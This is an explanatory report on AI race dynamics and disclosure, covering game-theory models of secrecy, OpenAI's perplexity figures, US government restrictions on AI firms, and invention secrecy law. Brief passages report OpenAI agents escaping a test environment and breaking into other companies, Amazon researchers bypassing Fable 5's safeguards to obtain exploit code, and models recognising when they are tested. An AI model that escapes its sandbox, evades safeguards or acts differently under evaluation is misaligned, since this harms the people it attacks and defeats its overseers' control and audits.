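When two teams know each other's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, e, up to a maximum of 1. The laggard can win only if its safety level is below the leader's by more than the lead. If the lead is 0.3 and e is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. At any higher level, the laggard could overtake it and still have some chance of success, which is better for the laggard than losing. At the same enmity, a leader ahead by 1 or more can be completely safe.

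When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the biggest risks, but strong ones usually win. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same safety level. The table shows the results of Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for two teams.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, e = 1 and µ = 2 | Chance of disaster, e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
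| No capabilities | 0% | 50% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both columns, but few developers are ignorant of their own abilities, and no disclosure policy could change that, so the realistic choice is between the last two rows. Publishing capabilities raises the danger in the first column and lowers it in the second, where the teams are less hostile and skill matters less than risk-taking. The paper therefore supports secrecy less strongly than its reputation suggests.

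Each team in the model also chooses only once, so the teams cannot watch one another, slow down together or punish a team that cheats. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

### When the leader might still lose

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allow for luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They add a number, m, for how decisive a lead is. The chance of winning with a lead of d is 1 / (1 + e^(−md)), where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance when m is 1 and over 99% when m is 10.

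Adding luck to the model largely reverses the conclusion. Publishing capabilities still leads rivals to relax if they learn they are far apart and to cut safety drastically if they learn they are close. But when a small lead doesn't guarantee a win, cutting safety helps less, and the calming effect is the larger of the two. Emery-Xu and colleagues found public information safer than private information except in highly decisive races, where a small lead almost guarantees a win.

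It is hard to say which kind of race AI is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small leads to be more decisive when a technology improves on an existing one, as most new language models do. But AI companies often overtake each other, which suggests that luck and new ideas still matter. Their model also treats capability as fixed, so a rival can learn how strong the leader is but cannot improve by learning from the leader.

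In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) distinguishes between the things a developer might be open about. He thought openness about safety measures and goals was probably good in both the short and the long term. But he thought openness about source code, science and possibly capability could make the race so close that no developer could win using a safety method that caused any delay. A developer two years ahead can spend six months on testing and keep its lead, but one that is a month ahead cannot. Publishing a training method is more likely to shrink a lead this way than publishing a score.

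### Announcing a half-finished invention

Developers must also decide whether to reveal a breakthrough before they have a product. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models a two-stage race between two firms in which the first stage may be impossible. A firm that solves the first stage can announce its solution and claim a reward, but its rival can then use the solution to start the second stage. If the firm stays silent, it can work on the second stage alone, but it may have to share the first reward if its rival has also succeeded.

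Firms in this race announce an early success, hide a later one, and quit if they go long enough without success. They hide a later success because silence discourages the rival. Suppose the first stage has a 50% chance of being possible and, if it is, each firm would take two years on average to solve it. If neither firm announces anything, the chance that the stage is possible falls to 27% after one year and 12% after two, when a rival paying for research will soon give up. A firm that succeeds just before that point does better to say nothing and wait for the rival to quit.

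Song and Zhao's result therefore suggests that announcing a breakthrough can keep a race going by proving that the problem can be solved. They also note that in earlier models of two-stage races, firms compete hardest when they are close together, and sharing the first-stage discovery puts them level. AI developers have more reason to keep quiet than the firms in Song and Zhao's model. The second stage costs nothing in the model, whereas turning an AI discovery into a product can cost billions of dollars. AI developers also seldom have anything like a patent to secure their reward for the first stage.

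### Slowing down together

By 2026 AI companies were discussing whether to slow down, and what they would need to know about each other to do so. In July more than 1,200 of their employees signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international system for slowing AI development. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. In September Dario Amodei also called for pacing the frontier.

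Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the obstacle to a slowdown as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do. If that is right, publishing progress won't do much to slow the race, because a company that sees its rival slow down will still race. But some companies may prefer to slow down as long as their rivals do too. At the World Economic Forum in January, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it, and Amodei agreed. They gave up nothing by saying so, but if they were sincere, the companies mainly need assurance that their rivals would pause too.

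In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model when such assurance would work. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady, slower pace. Whenever the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, the firms risk a disaster that would end both their profits. If this risk is low, they race, and no arrangement to match the pace of safety research can last. If it is high, they can keep to that pace. If it is intermediate, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other.

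Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's internal progress stays hidden for a fixed lag, until the firm deploys a model. The firm can use the lag to race in secret, and by the time its rival finds out, the firm has a lead that the rival cannot close. A longer lag makes racing in secret more tempting.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the lag can matter. A firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits at a rate of 100% a year, and its rival's progress lowers them at 80%. Both firms discount future profits at 30% a year, and safety research moves at half of full speed. The disaster rate applies only while capability is ahead of safety research.

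| Annual disaster rate | Longest lag at which firms can keep to a safe pace |
|---|---|
| Under 10% | None |
| 12% | 3 months |
| 15% | 7 months |
| 20% | 14 months |
| 50% or more | Any lag |

Anthropic's release gap of roughly two to four months would be close to the limit at a rate of 12% and well within it at 15%. Nobody knows the real rate, so the table cannot show whether today's gaps are short enough, but it does show that companies need to see each other's work sooner if they think disaster is unlikely. Fudenberg and Koh suggest stationing outside evaluators such as METR inside the companies, which would shorten the lag without waiting for a release.

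In the model, an undeployed system neither earns money nor endangers anyone. But developers use undeployed systems to speed up their research. In July, OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies. Hidden progress may therefore be more tempting and more dangerous than in the model. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that safety research advances at the same rate whatever the firms do, and that a firm learns nothing it can copy from seeing a rival's progress.

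*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies what happens when firms cannot quickly tell that a rival has stopped developing a technology. In this model, stopping is permanent, and the danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it. If firms see each other stop immediately, both eventually stop. If they find out too slowly, both may race forever, because neither can count on the other to respond in time if it stops.

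Faster news can also do harm when firms distrust each other. Suppose, using the example values in *Racing to Ruin*, that each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop at all. If news of a stop takes three units of time on average to reach the other firm, two willing firms can still agree to stop on the same date. If it takes one unit, the agreement fails, because each firm would rather keep racing until it confirms that the other has stopped. If it takes half a unit, a firm gains by stopping first, since a willing rival will follow quickly. A moderate amount of transparency may therefore be worse than either less or more.

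A leader could also share some of its discoveries in return for the laggard's agreement not to pursue one kind of technology. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) find that when the rewards for dominance are high, such a pact works only if the gap between the two is neither too wide nor too narrow.

### OpenAI's perplexity figures

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The paper disclosed a measure of the company's internal progress, scores for how well its models predict text, and OpenAI asked its competitors to do the same. Pachocki wanted the industry to use such scores to agree on limits to AI development.

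A language model reads text as tokens and gives a probability to each possible next one. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives the right token a probability of 50% the first time and 25% the second, the two values of −ln(p) are 0.69 and 1.39, and its log-perplexity is 1.04. A lower log-perplexity means better predictions. OpenAI tested its models on part of its private codebase, which it had kept out of their training.

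| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| The OpenAI model that began producing major mathematical results | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% |

The last column is the geometric mean, which equals e^(−log-perplexity) if OpenAI used natural logarithms, as researchers usually do. Pachocki argued that new abilities have repeatedly appeared as log-perplexity fell, even though the improvements look small. He expected the gains to shrink as models approached the limit of what anyone could predict, but each one to bring a larger jump in ability.

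He proposed that developers agree on a first limit, defined by perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross it until they had reached a specific safety milestone, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. Further limits would follow. He also warned that safety auditing would become less reliable as models improved, because they would more often recognise when they were being tested.

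Pachocki himself acknowledged that companies use different test data, that perplexity does not correspond to any useful task, and that nobody knows how low it can go. It also ignores improvements made after a model's initial training on large amounts of text. To show how much this leaves out, thezvi pointed out that on OpenAI's graph GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, a model almost three years older. Most of the progress in between came from teaching models to reason, which a limit based only on perplexity would have missed.

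Comparisons between companies are also difficult because each divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 300. If one company's software splits the passage into 300 tokens and the other's into 400, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, suggested dividing by the number of bytes in the passage instead, which would remove this difference. The problem may even affect OpenAI's graph, since the company changed how it splits text after GPT-4. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, worried that the graph's shape was an artefact of measurement, though thezvi doubted it.

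Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. This is a serious problem for the proposed limits, because if developers cannot tell what a model scoring 0.70 will do, they have little basis other than caution for choosing between a limit of 0.68 and one of 0.72.

### An invitation or an advertisement?

OpenAI gave away useful information by publishing the figures. Pachocki conceded that they would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", and the METR employee known as Tenobrus, speaking personally, praised the company for releasing so much valuable data. The post also contains details that a pure advertisement would probably omit. OpenAI attributed the steep improvement in its 2026 scores mostly to long-term research and spending on computing power, and only in smaller part to automation,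 although a larger role for AI would have made a better story for investors.

But the graph is also good publicity for OpenAI, which has been seeking new investment. It shows rapid improvement and an even better internal model on the way. Outsiders cannot check the scores without the models and the private test data. Above all, OpenAI has not said that it will stop at any point. PYMNTS noted that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date, so OpenAI could abandon the idea without breaking a promise.

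Disclosing the scores is a real concession, because rivals can use them whatever OpenAI does next, but the call for restraint is still close to cheap talk. A single disclosure also does little to shorten the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model. To shorten it, OpenAI would have to keep publishing scores soon after it trains each new model.

Microsoft replied by testing MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's data, with OpenAI's permission, and promised to keep sharing its progress. The model's score was close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft's reply is encouraging, but the company is a major investor in OpenAI and already split text the same way, so replying was easier for it than it would be for a competitor. Researchers at Google DeepMind cautioned that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

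thezvi called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own scores, and argued that even figures that nobody could compare across companies would show how fast each was moving. He also saw why Anthropic might hesitate. As a newly listed company it was in a quiet period until 14 December, and shareholders might ask why a figure important enough to publish had not appeared in its S-1. The S-1 itself cautioned that Anthropic's call to pace the frontier did not describe its own plans for developing or releasing models.

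Any competitor that answers with its own scores will reveal how far it is from OpenAI. If the companies are nearly level, the scores could push them to hurry before they agree on a limit. OpenAI could reduce that risk by naming a score at which it would stop if specified rivals did too, and by letting an outside evaluator measure all of them.

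## Do AI companies hide capability for fear of nationalization?

Nationalization is when a government takes ownership or control of a private company or its technology. The United States has not nationalized any frontier AI developer, but in 2026 it restricted models from two, and people in the industry openly discussed whether a takeover might follow.

The argument that fear of nationalization leads companies to hide their best systems has four steps. A visibly powerful model attracts officials' attention, and that attention leads to government control. Companies want to avoid that control, and hiding a model makes it less likely. The evidence is strong for the first step and gets weaker after that.

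Claude Mythos Preview drew governments' attention within weeks of its announcement in April. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports from early June that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Mythos was the main reason American and Chinese officials considered a dialogue on frontier AI at their presidents' May summit. Axios reported that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned later in June that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was months away.

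### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government's first clash with Anthropic in 2026 began before Mythos and had little to do with a new capability. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

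In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly threatened to make Anthropic drop its conditions by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defence. He also threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would keep its products out of military work. Amodei called the threats contradictory because they implied that Claude was both essential and dangerous. Hegseth made the designation in March, after Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models.

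Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the first designation was "unlawful retaliation" for Anthropic's public criticism (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one. That ruling could expose other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Anthropic has challenged the decision, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), but defence contractors must comply with the designation in the meantime.

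Hiding Claude's capabilities would not have prevented a dispute over how the Pentagon could use it. If anything, Anthropic suffered for being open about its restrictions. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the court's majority cited the company's admission that it builds limits into Claude. The dissenting judge thought the law did not cover a contractor that enforced its restrictions honestly and openly. Another contractor might decide to say less about its safeguards, but that would conceal its model's restrictions rather than its capabilities.

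The Pentagon also found that it could manage without Claude, and a government that can switch suppliers has less reason to take one over. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the Pentagon claimed to have moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June restrictions were more closely connected with capability. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive security work.

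Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the letter required the company to get permission before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could use either model. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

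Officials acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models. The researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics about the security concern. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt almost all new releases.

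Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later claimed that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so Amazon and the government, which had the report, could repeat the comparison.

On 26 June the government let some American users return to Mythos 5. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported that around 100 organisations regained access and that the original order had also affected the NSA. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable to the public the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter, which it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also rejected harmless programming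 requests more often.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to assign staff to help test them. It would tell officials about serious failures of its safeguards and share its misuse reports before publishing them, and it committed computing power to joint research. The government therefore ended the dispute with more access to Anthropic's future models than before.

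These events only partly support the claim that attention leads to control. Anthropic advertised Mythos Preview's abilities in April, and for two months the government responded mostly with meetings and joint work. It imposed controls only after Anthropic released a related model to the public and someone reported a way around the safeguards. To avoid this, Anthropic would have had to give up selling the model, since keeping quiet about its scores would have done little.

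### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to government officials for about a month before releasing it, and Altman discussed the model at the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Officials then asked OpenAI to limit the release, and on 26 June it gave access to around 20 companies that the government had approved. OpenAI had expected to stagger the release, but not to need approval for each customer.

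The government's formal policy was voluntary. Under an executive order Trump had signed earlier that month, developers could offer officials access to powerful models for up to 30 days before a wider release (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI called its own limits voluntary too. But The Decoder reported that Altman told staff the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had called him even after OpenAI shared its plans. OpenAI may not have felt free to refuse, having just seen a rival lose two models.

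OpenAI said this process should not become the long-term default, because it kept good tools from people who needed them, including network defenders. The company accepted the limits as the quickest way to a wide release, which followed in July.

GPT-5.6 is the clearest case of a company losing some control because it showed officials a capability. But OpenAI lost only a few weeks of sales, and unlike Anthropic, it did not have to withdraw a product customers were already using. No one can know whether a surprise release would have led to something worse.

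### What executives say about nationalization

During the Pentagon dispute, several executives discussed nationalization directly. Wilkins's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes Alex Karp, head of Palantir, which sells software to the military. Karp warned that the government would nationalize Silicon Valley's technology if the industry took white-collar jobs while refusing to help the armed forces. Elon Musk replied that this was a "good point".

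Altman sounded less alarmed. He said he had long thought it might be better if building artificial general intelligence were a government project, but he considered that unlikely on the current path.

None of the three proposed hiding anything. Karp's remedy was to cooperate with the military, which would also suit Palantir's business. Altman's remark counts against the argument's third step, since a chief executive who sees some merit in government ownership may not try hard to avoid it. But public remarks like these commit the speaker to little, and Altman's company later objected to a much milder form of control.

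Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company's prospectus listed the Pentagon's designation and the June controls, and warned that similar actions could follow. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* adds that Anthropic named investigations, selective enforcement and visa decisions among the risks, and linked them partly to its public positions on AI safety and regulation. A company that fears retaliation for its public positions has more reason to withhold its opinions than its test scores.

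### Soft nationalization

Full ownership is only the most extreme form of control. Soft nationalization is growing government control through contracts, licences, export rules and security demands, without a change of ownership. The Cairo Review describes it as a series of stages:

| Stage | What the government gains |
|---|---|
| Visibility | Reports on models, large computing clusters and incidents |
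| Conditional permission | A say over some training runs, releases and users |
| Operational integration | Classified development, secure facilities and priority access |
| Hard nationalization | Ownership or direct command of the company |

The first stage began in 2023, when President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require developers of powerful models to report safety-test results and large computing clusters. The June controls and the GPT-5.6 limits belong to the second stage, though both were temporary. Some officials and politicians have considered going further. In June, Trump expressed interest in public stakes in leading AI companies, and a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with artificial superintelligence.

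Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write Trump's AI plan, thinks a full government takeover would defeat its own purpose. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he notes that foreigners make up as much as half the research staff at frontier companies, and doubts that a secret government project could employ them. He also doubts that taxpayers would agree to pay hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres. The June order showed the first problem on a small scale by barring Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's own models.

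Nationalization would also face legal obstacles. In 1952 the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it. Even if Congress authorised a takeover, the Constitution would require the government to pay for what it took, and Anthropic alone was worth about $1.3 trillion after its first day of trading.

These arguments are persuasive while officials treat AI as an important industry. They would matter less if the government believed a rival was about to gain a decisive military advantage, because Congress could pass a law quickly and the expense might seem minor.

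Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects governments to control AI much more tightly even if they don't take over the companies. In *Locked Down*, he argues that modern states have repeatedly brought dangerous technologies under their authority, and that AI is easier to control than most because it depends on large data centres and vulnerable investments. Companies can tell officials that theft or misuse is unlikely, but an intelligence agency may want a guarantee. He thinks developers already go along with informal requests, partly because they fear what the government would do if they refused and partly because they worry about their own products.

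Leicht's forecast and Ball's objections are compatible, because a developer can remain privately owned and still lose the right to decide when it releases a model and who may use it. Losing that control is probably the more realistic fear for the next few years, and it could give a company a motive to hide a model even if the company thought nationalization impossible.

### What openness can buy

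Companies also want things from the government, which weakens the third step. They need chips, electricity and permits, and they benefit from military contracts and help against foreign spies. Showing officials a strong model early may help a company get these things and influence the rules that later apply to it. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the law sets out a fair and transparent process.

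Early openness doesn't guarantee good treatment. Anthropic spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the government before the launch, but this did not prevent the export controls. The testing may have helped to end them, since officials already knew the company's staff and methods, but nobody outside the talks can tell how much.

Concealment could make government control more likely if officials discover it. The Cairo Review lists four events that could push Washington towards much stronger control: a model that crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, military dependence on frontier models, a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough, and "loss of visibility", meaning that regulators learn too late of a major training run or a jump in capability. A company can hide a dangerous model to keep officials from noticing that it has crossed the threshold, but if they find out, the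 loss of visibility will give them a second reason to intervene.

No known case shows how Washington would treat an AI company caught hiding a powerful model. Concealing its diesel emissions cost Volkswagen more than $30 billion, which suggests that the punishment could be severe. But Volkswagen had broken the law, and an AI developer may have no duty to report a model it uses only internally.

### When hiding lowers the risk

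The fourth step depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose, for example, that the government intervenes with probability 0.1 if a company discloses a powerful model, with probability 0.5 if it discovers a hidden one, and never if a hidden model stays undiscovered. The risk of intervention from hiding is then 0.5 times the chance of discovery, which is lower than the 0.1 risk from disclosing only if the chance of discovery is below 0.2.

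Hiding halves the risk of intervention to 5% if the chance of discovery is 10%, but doubles it to 20% if the chance of discovery is 40%. The table shows how the break-even point changes with other invented values.

| Chance of intervention after disclosure | Chance after discovered concealment | Hiding lowers the risk if discovery is less likely than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 20% |
| 30% | 50% | 60% |
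| 10% | 90% | 11% |
| 30% | 90% | 33% |

After the events of June, a developer might reasonably raise its estimate of the first probability, perhaps from 10% to 30%. With the second probability still at 50%, hiding would then make sense even with a 50% chance of discovery. The government may therefore have made concealment more attractive by restricting models that companies had already shown it.

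If control after concealment would harm a company twice as much as control after disclosure, the break-even point in the first row falls from 20% to 10%. A secret with an 8% chance of coming out each year has about a 2% chance of coming out within three months and a 22% chance within three years, so short delays are much safer than permanent secrecy. But a company that releases the model after three months will face the same officials then, so the delay mostly postpones the risk.

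The real chance of discovery depends on employees, spies and business partners. Amazon's role in June shows that a partner can report a problem to the government. The calculation also favors concealment because it assumes the government won't intervene if a model stays undiscovered. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about a model the Pentagon already used, so Anthropic could not have avoided the dispute by hiding a newer one.

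### Did companies disclose less after June 2026?

Axios suggested that companies might become wary of showing their best models, but this was only an inference. Nobody appears to have measured disclosure systematically before and after June.

In the individual cases, AI companies did not generally retreat from disclosure or act like they were trying to look weak. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* notes that OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture, training data and methods, but describes this as the company's usual practice. OpenAI still published test results and details of its safeguards. Over the next five months, Anthropic let METR examine its internal data, and OpenAI published mathematics produced by an unreleased model, as well as figures on the company's internal progress.

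The June restrictions may have affected how companies described their models while officials were deciding what to do. In April, Anthropic had stressed Mythos Preview's exceptional hacking ability, but in June it stressed that Fable offered no unique offensive capabilities. OpenAI described the strongest GPT-5.6 model as better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks. Both statements may have been accurate, since Fable had safeguards that Mythos Preview lacked. By September, Anthropic was again advertising a model as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any it had released.

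In June, Anthropic promised to give officials models and misuse reports before the public sees them, so private disclosure to the government probably increased. A company that feared government control above all would want officials to know no more than the public.

Published material cannot rule out concealment, because a successfully hidden model leaves no public trace. Better evidence would be an internal message or a former employee's account showing that a company withheld a result to avoid officials' notice. The best-documented omissions since June are Anthropic's redactions from METR's report, and Anthropic's explanation of them did not mention the government.

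## Can a government order a private company's technology kept secret?

A government can issue a secrecy order, which forbids the owner of privately developed technology from disclosing it. American law allows such orders for inventions described in patent applications, and it treats most information about nuclear weapons as secret, no matter who produced it. No American law does the same for AI in general, although export rules and government contracts can have a similar effect.

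### How the Invention Secrecy Act works

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for publishing a description that a skilled reader could follow. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government withhold the patent and order the invention kept secret. The process can start in two ways under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*. If the government has a property interest in the invention, often because it paid for the research, the agency concerned asks the Patent Office for a secrecy order. Otherwise, Patent Office staff screen the application and show it to the defence agencies if they think publication might be harmful. If an agency decides that disclosure would damage national security, the Patent Office must issue the order. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980)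 describes the Patent Office as serving the agencies in this process.

The staff work from a secret list of sensitive technologies. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) describes a 1971 version that included solar generators, inflatable boats and a category for computers. The government has released later lists almost entirely blacked out, so an AI researcher can only guess which applications would attract attention.

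A peacetime order lasts one year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely. Orders issued in wartime or a national emergency last until some months after it ends. The emergency President Truman declared in December 1950 kept orders in force without review until March 1979. Orders can also last after the need for secrecy has ended. In one case the House committee describes, the Air Force declassified radar-absorbing tiles made by a Michigan company, Conductron, in September 1970, but the secrecy order on the patent application stayed in force until February 1975.

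Anyone who knowingly breaks a secrecy order risks a fine of up to $10,000 and up to two years in prison, under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*. The Patent Office can also declare the invention abandoned, which ends any claim to compensation. The inventor may appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, but Nestor thinks this is unlikely to succeed because the inventor may not know why the agency objected.

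An inventor can claim compensation once the Patent Office decides that the invention would otherwise qualify for a patent. If the inventor and the agency cannot agree on a full settlement, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair. An agency that put the damage at $4 million could pay up to $3 million, and the inventor could sue for more.

The House committee called inventors' right to compensation for secrecy orders "more illusory than real". It heard that the Defense Department had received only 29 claims since 1945, while the armed services' patent board had requested more than 41,000 secrecy orders. The department had denied ten of the claims and settled eight, five of them only after the inventor sued.

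Inventors struggle to prove that they lost sales of something they could not show to customers. James Constant, whose radar work was under a secrecy order, persuaded a court in 1980 that lost financing and licences could count as damage. He still received nothing after a trial because the court found his evidence speculative, according to Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*.

### How many orders are in force

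The latest Patent Office figures show 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. They appear in *Invention Secrecy Activity*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that monitors government secrecy. "Private" orders are those imposed on inventors who developed the invention without government employment or a government contract.

| Fiscal year | New orders | New private orders | In force at year end |
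|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 21 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 29 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 1 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 25 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 0 | 6,471 |

New secrecy orders rose almost eightfold in four years, but none of the 2024 orders applied to private inventors. The Navy and the Air Force requested 281 of that year's orders. An unofficial source, the video *Your patent sucks*, reports 6,543 orders in force and 18 orders on private inventors for 2025. If those figures are right, orders on private inventors have resumed.

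The Patent Office receives about 600,000 applications a year, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025). The five-year average is 15 secrecy orders on private inventions a year, or roughly one for every 40,000 applications. The risk is presumably much higher in fields that interest the armed services or the intelligence agencies.

### The cipher device and the voice scrambler

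In October 1977, a foundation linked to the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor there. Six months later, the Patent Office told Davida that he could go to prison if he explained the device's principles to anyone except federal agents. The office gave no reason for the order, did not say how long it would last, and did not tell him whether he could appeal (Wallerstein, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, 1982).

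Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. Reason's *Data Privacy* reports that they had built it in a garage with their own money. The order barred them from describing the invention to anyone who did not already know about it.

The secrecy orders on Davida's invention and the scrambler both came from concerns at the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. The inventors protested, and newspapers took up their cases. The government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the scrambler order that October. Bobby Inman, then the NSA's director, later blamed Davida's order on a bureaucratic error. The timing suggests that publicity mattered at least as much as any reassessment of the danger, but most inventors under secrecy orders cannot count on national press coverage.

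### Asking researchers to submit their papers

The NSA also worried about academic papers, which the Invention Secrecy Act does not cover unless their contents appear in a patent application. In 1977 one of its employees wrote from his home address to warn a professional society for engineers that speakers at its cryptography symposium could face prosecution under arms export law. Inman denied that the agency was behind the letter. The society held the symposium anyway and the government took no action, but some graduate students let their supervisors present their work.

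In 1980 a group of nine academics and officials, including the NSA's general counsel, began looking for a compromise. They considered making researchers submit every cryptography paper to the agency before publication, but rejected this partly because, without security clearances, they could not judge whether the secrecy was necessary. They recommended instead that authors voluntarily send their papers to the agency and to a journal at the same time. An author who disliked the agency's advice could ignore it or ask a five-member committee to review it.

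By 1982 the agency had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two. It settled both cases with the authors. Davida was the only member of the group to oppose the scheme, which he feared would become compulsory. The scheme stayed voluntary and faded after about a decade as commercial cryptography grew.

Wallerstein attributes some of the early success to unusual conditions. Only a few dozen people worked in the field, they published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the reviewing agency understood the work. AI research meets neither of the first two conditions, since a single large conference accepts thousands of papers. A voluntary scheme limited to frontier developers would be more manageable because only a few companies would need to take part, but those companies already withhold most of what a reviewer would want to block.

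The NSA's own complaint is more relevant to frontier AI. The agency feared that an author might skip the review and publish a "blockbuster" that did serious damage before anyone could object. The review worked for 46 ordinary papers, but it offers little protection against a dangerous paper whose author never submits it.

### Bernstein and published code

In the 1990s the US government controlled the export of strong encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and officials told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, and a federal judge held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech that the First Amendment protects.

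A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, voted two to one for Bernstein in May 1999. It held that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before anyone hears it, and that they gave officials too much discretion. But the court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, and a judge dismissed the remaining dispute in 2003. The Sixth Circuit did rule in 2000, in a separate case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, that source code is protected speech.

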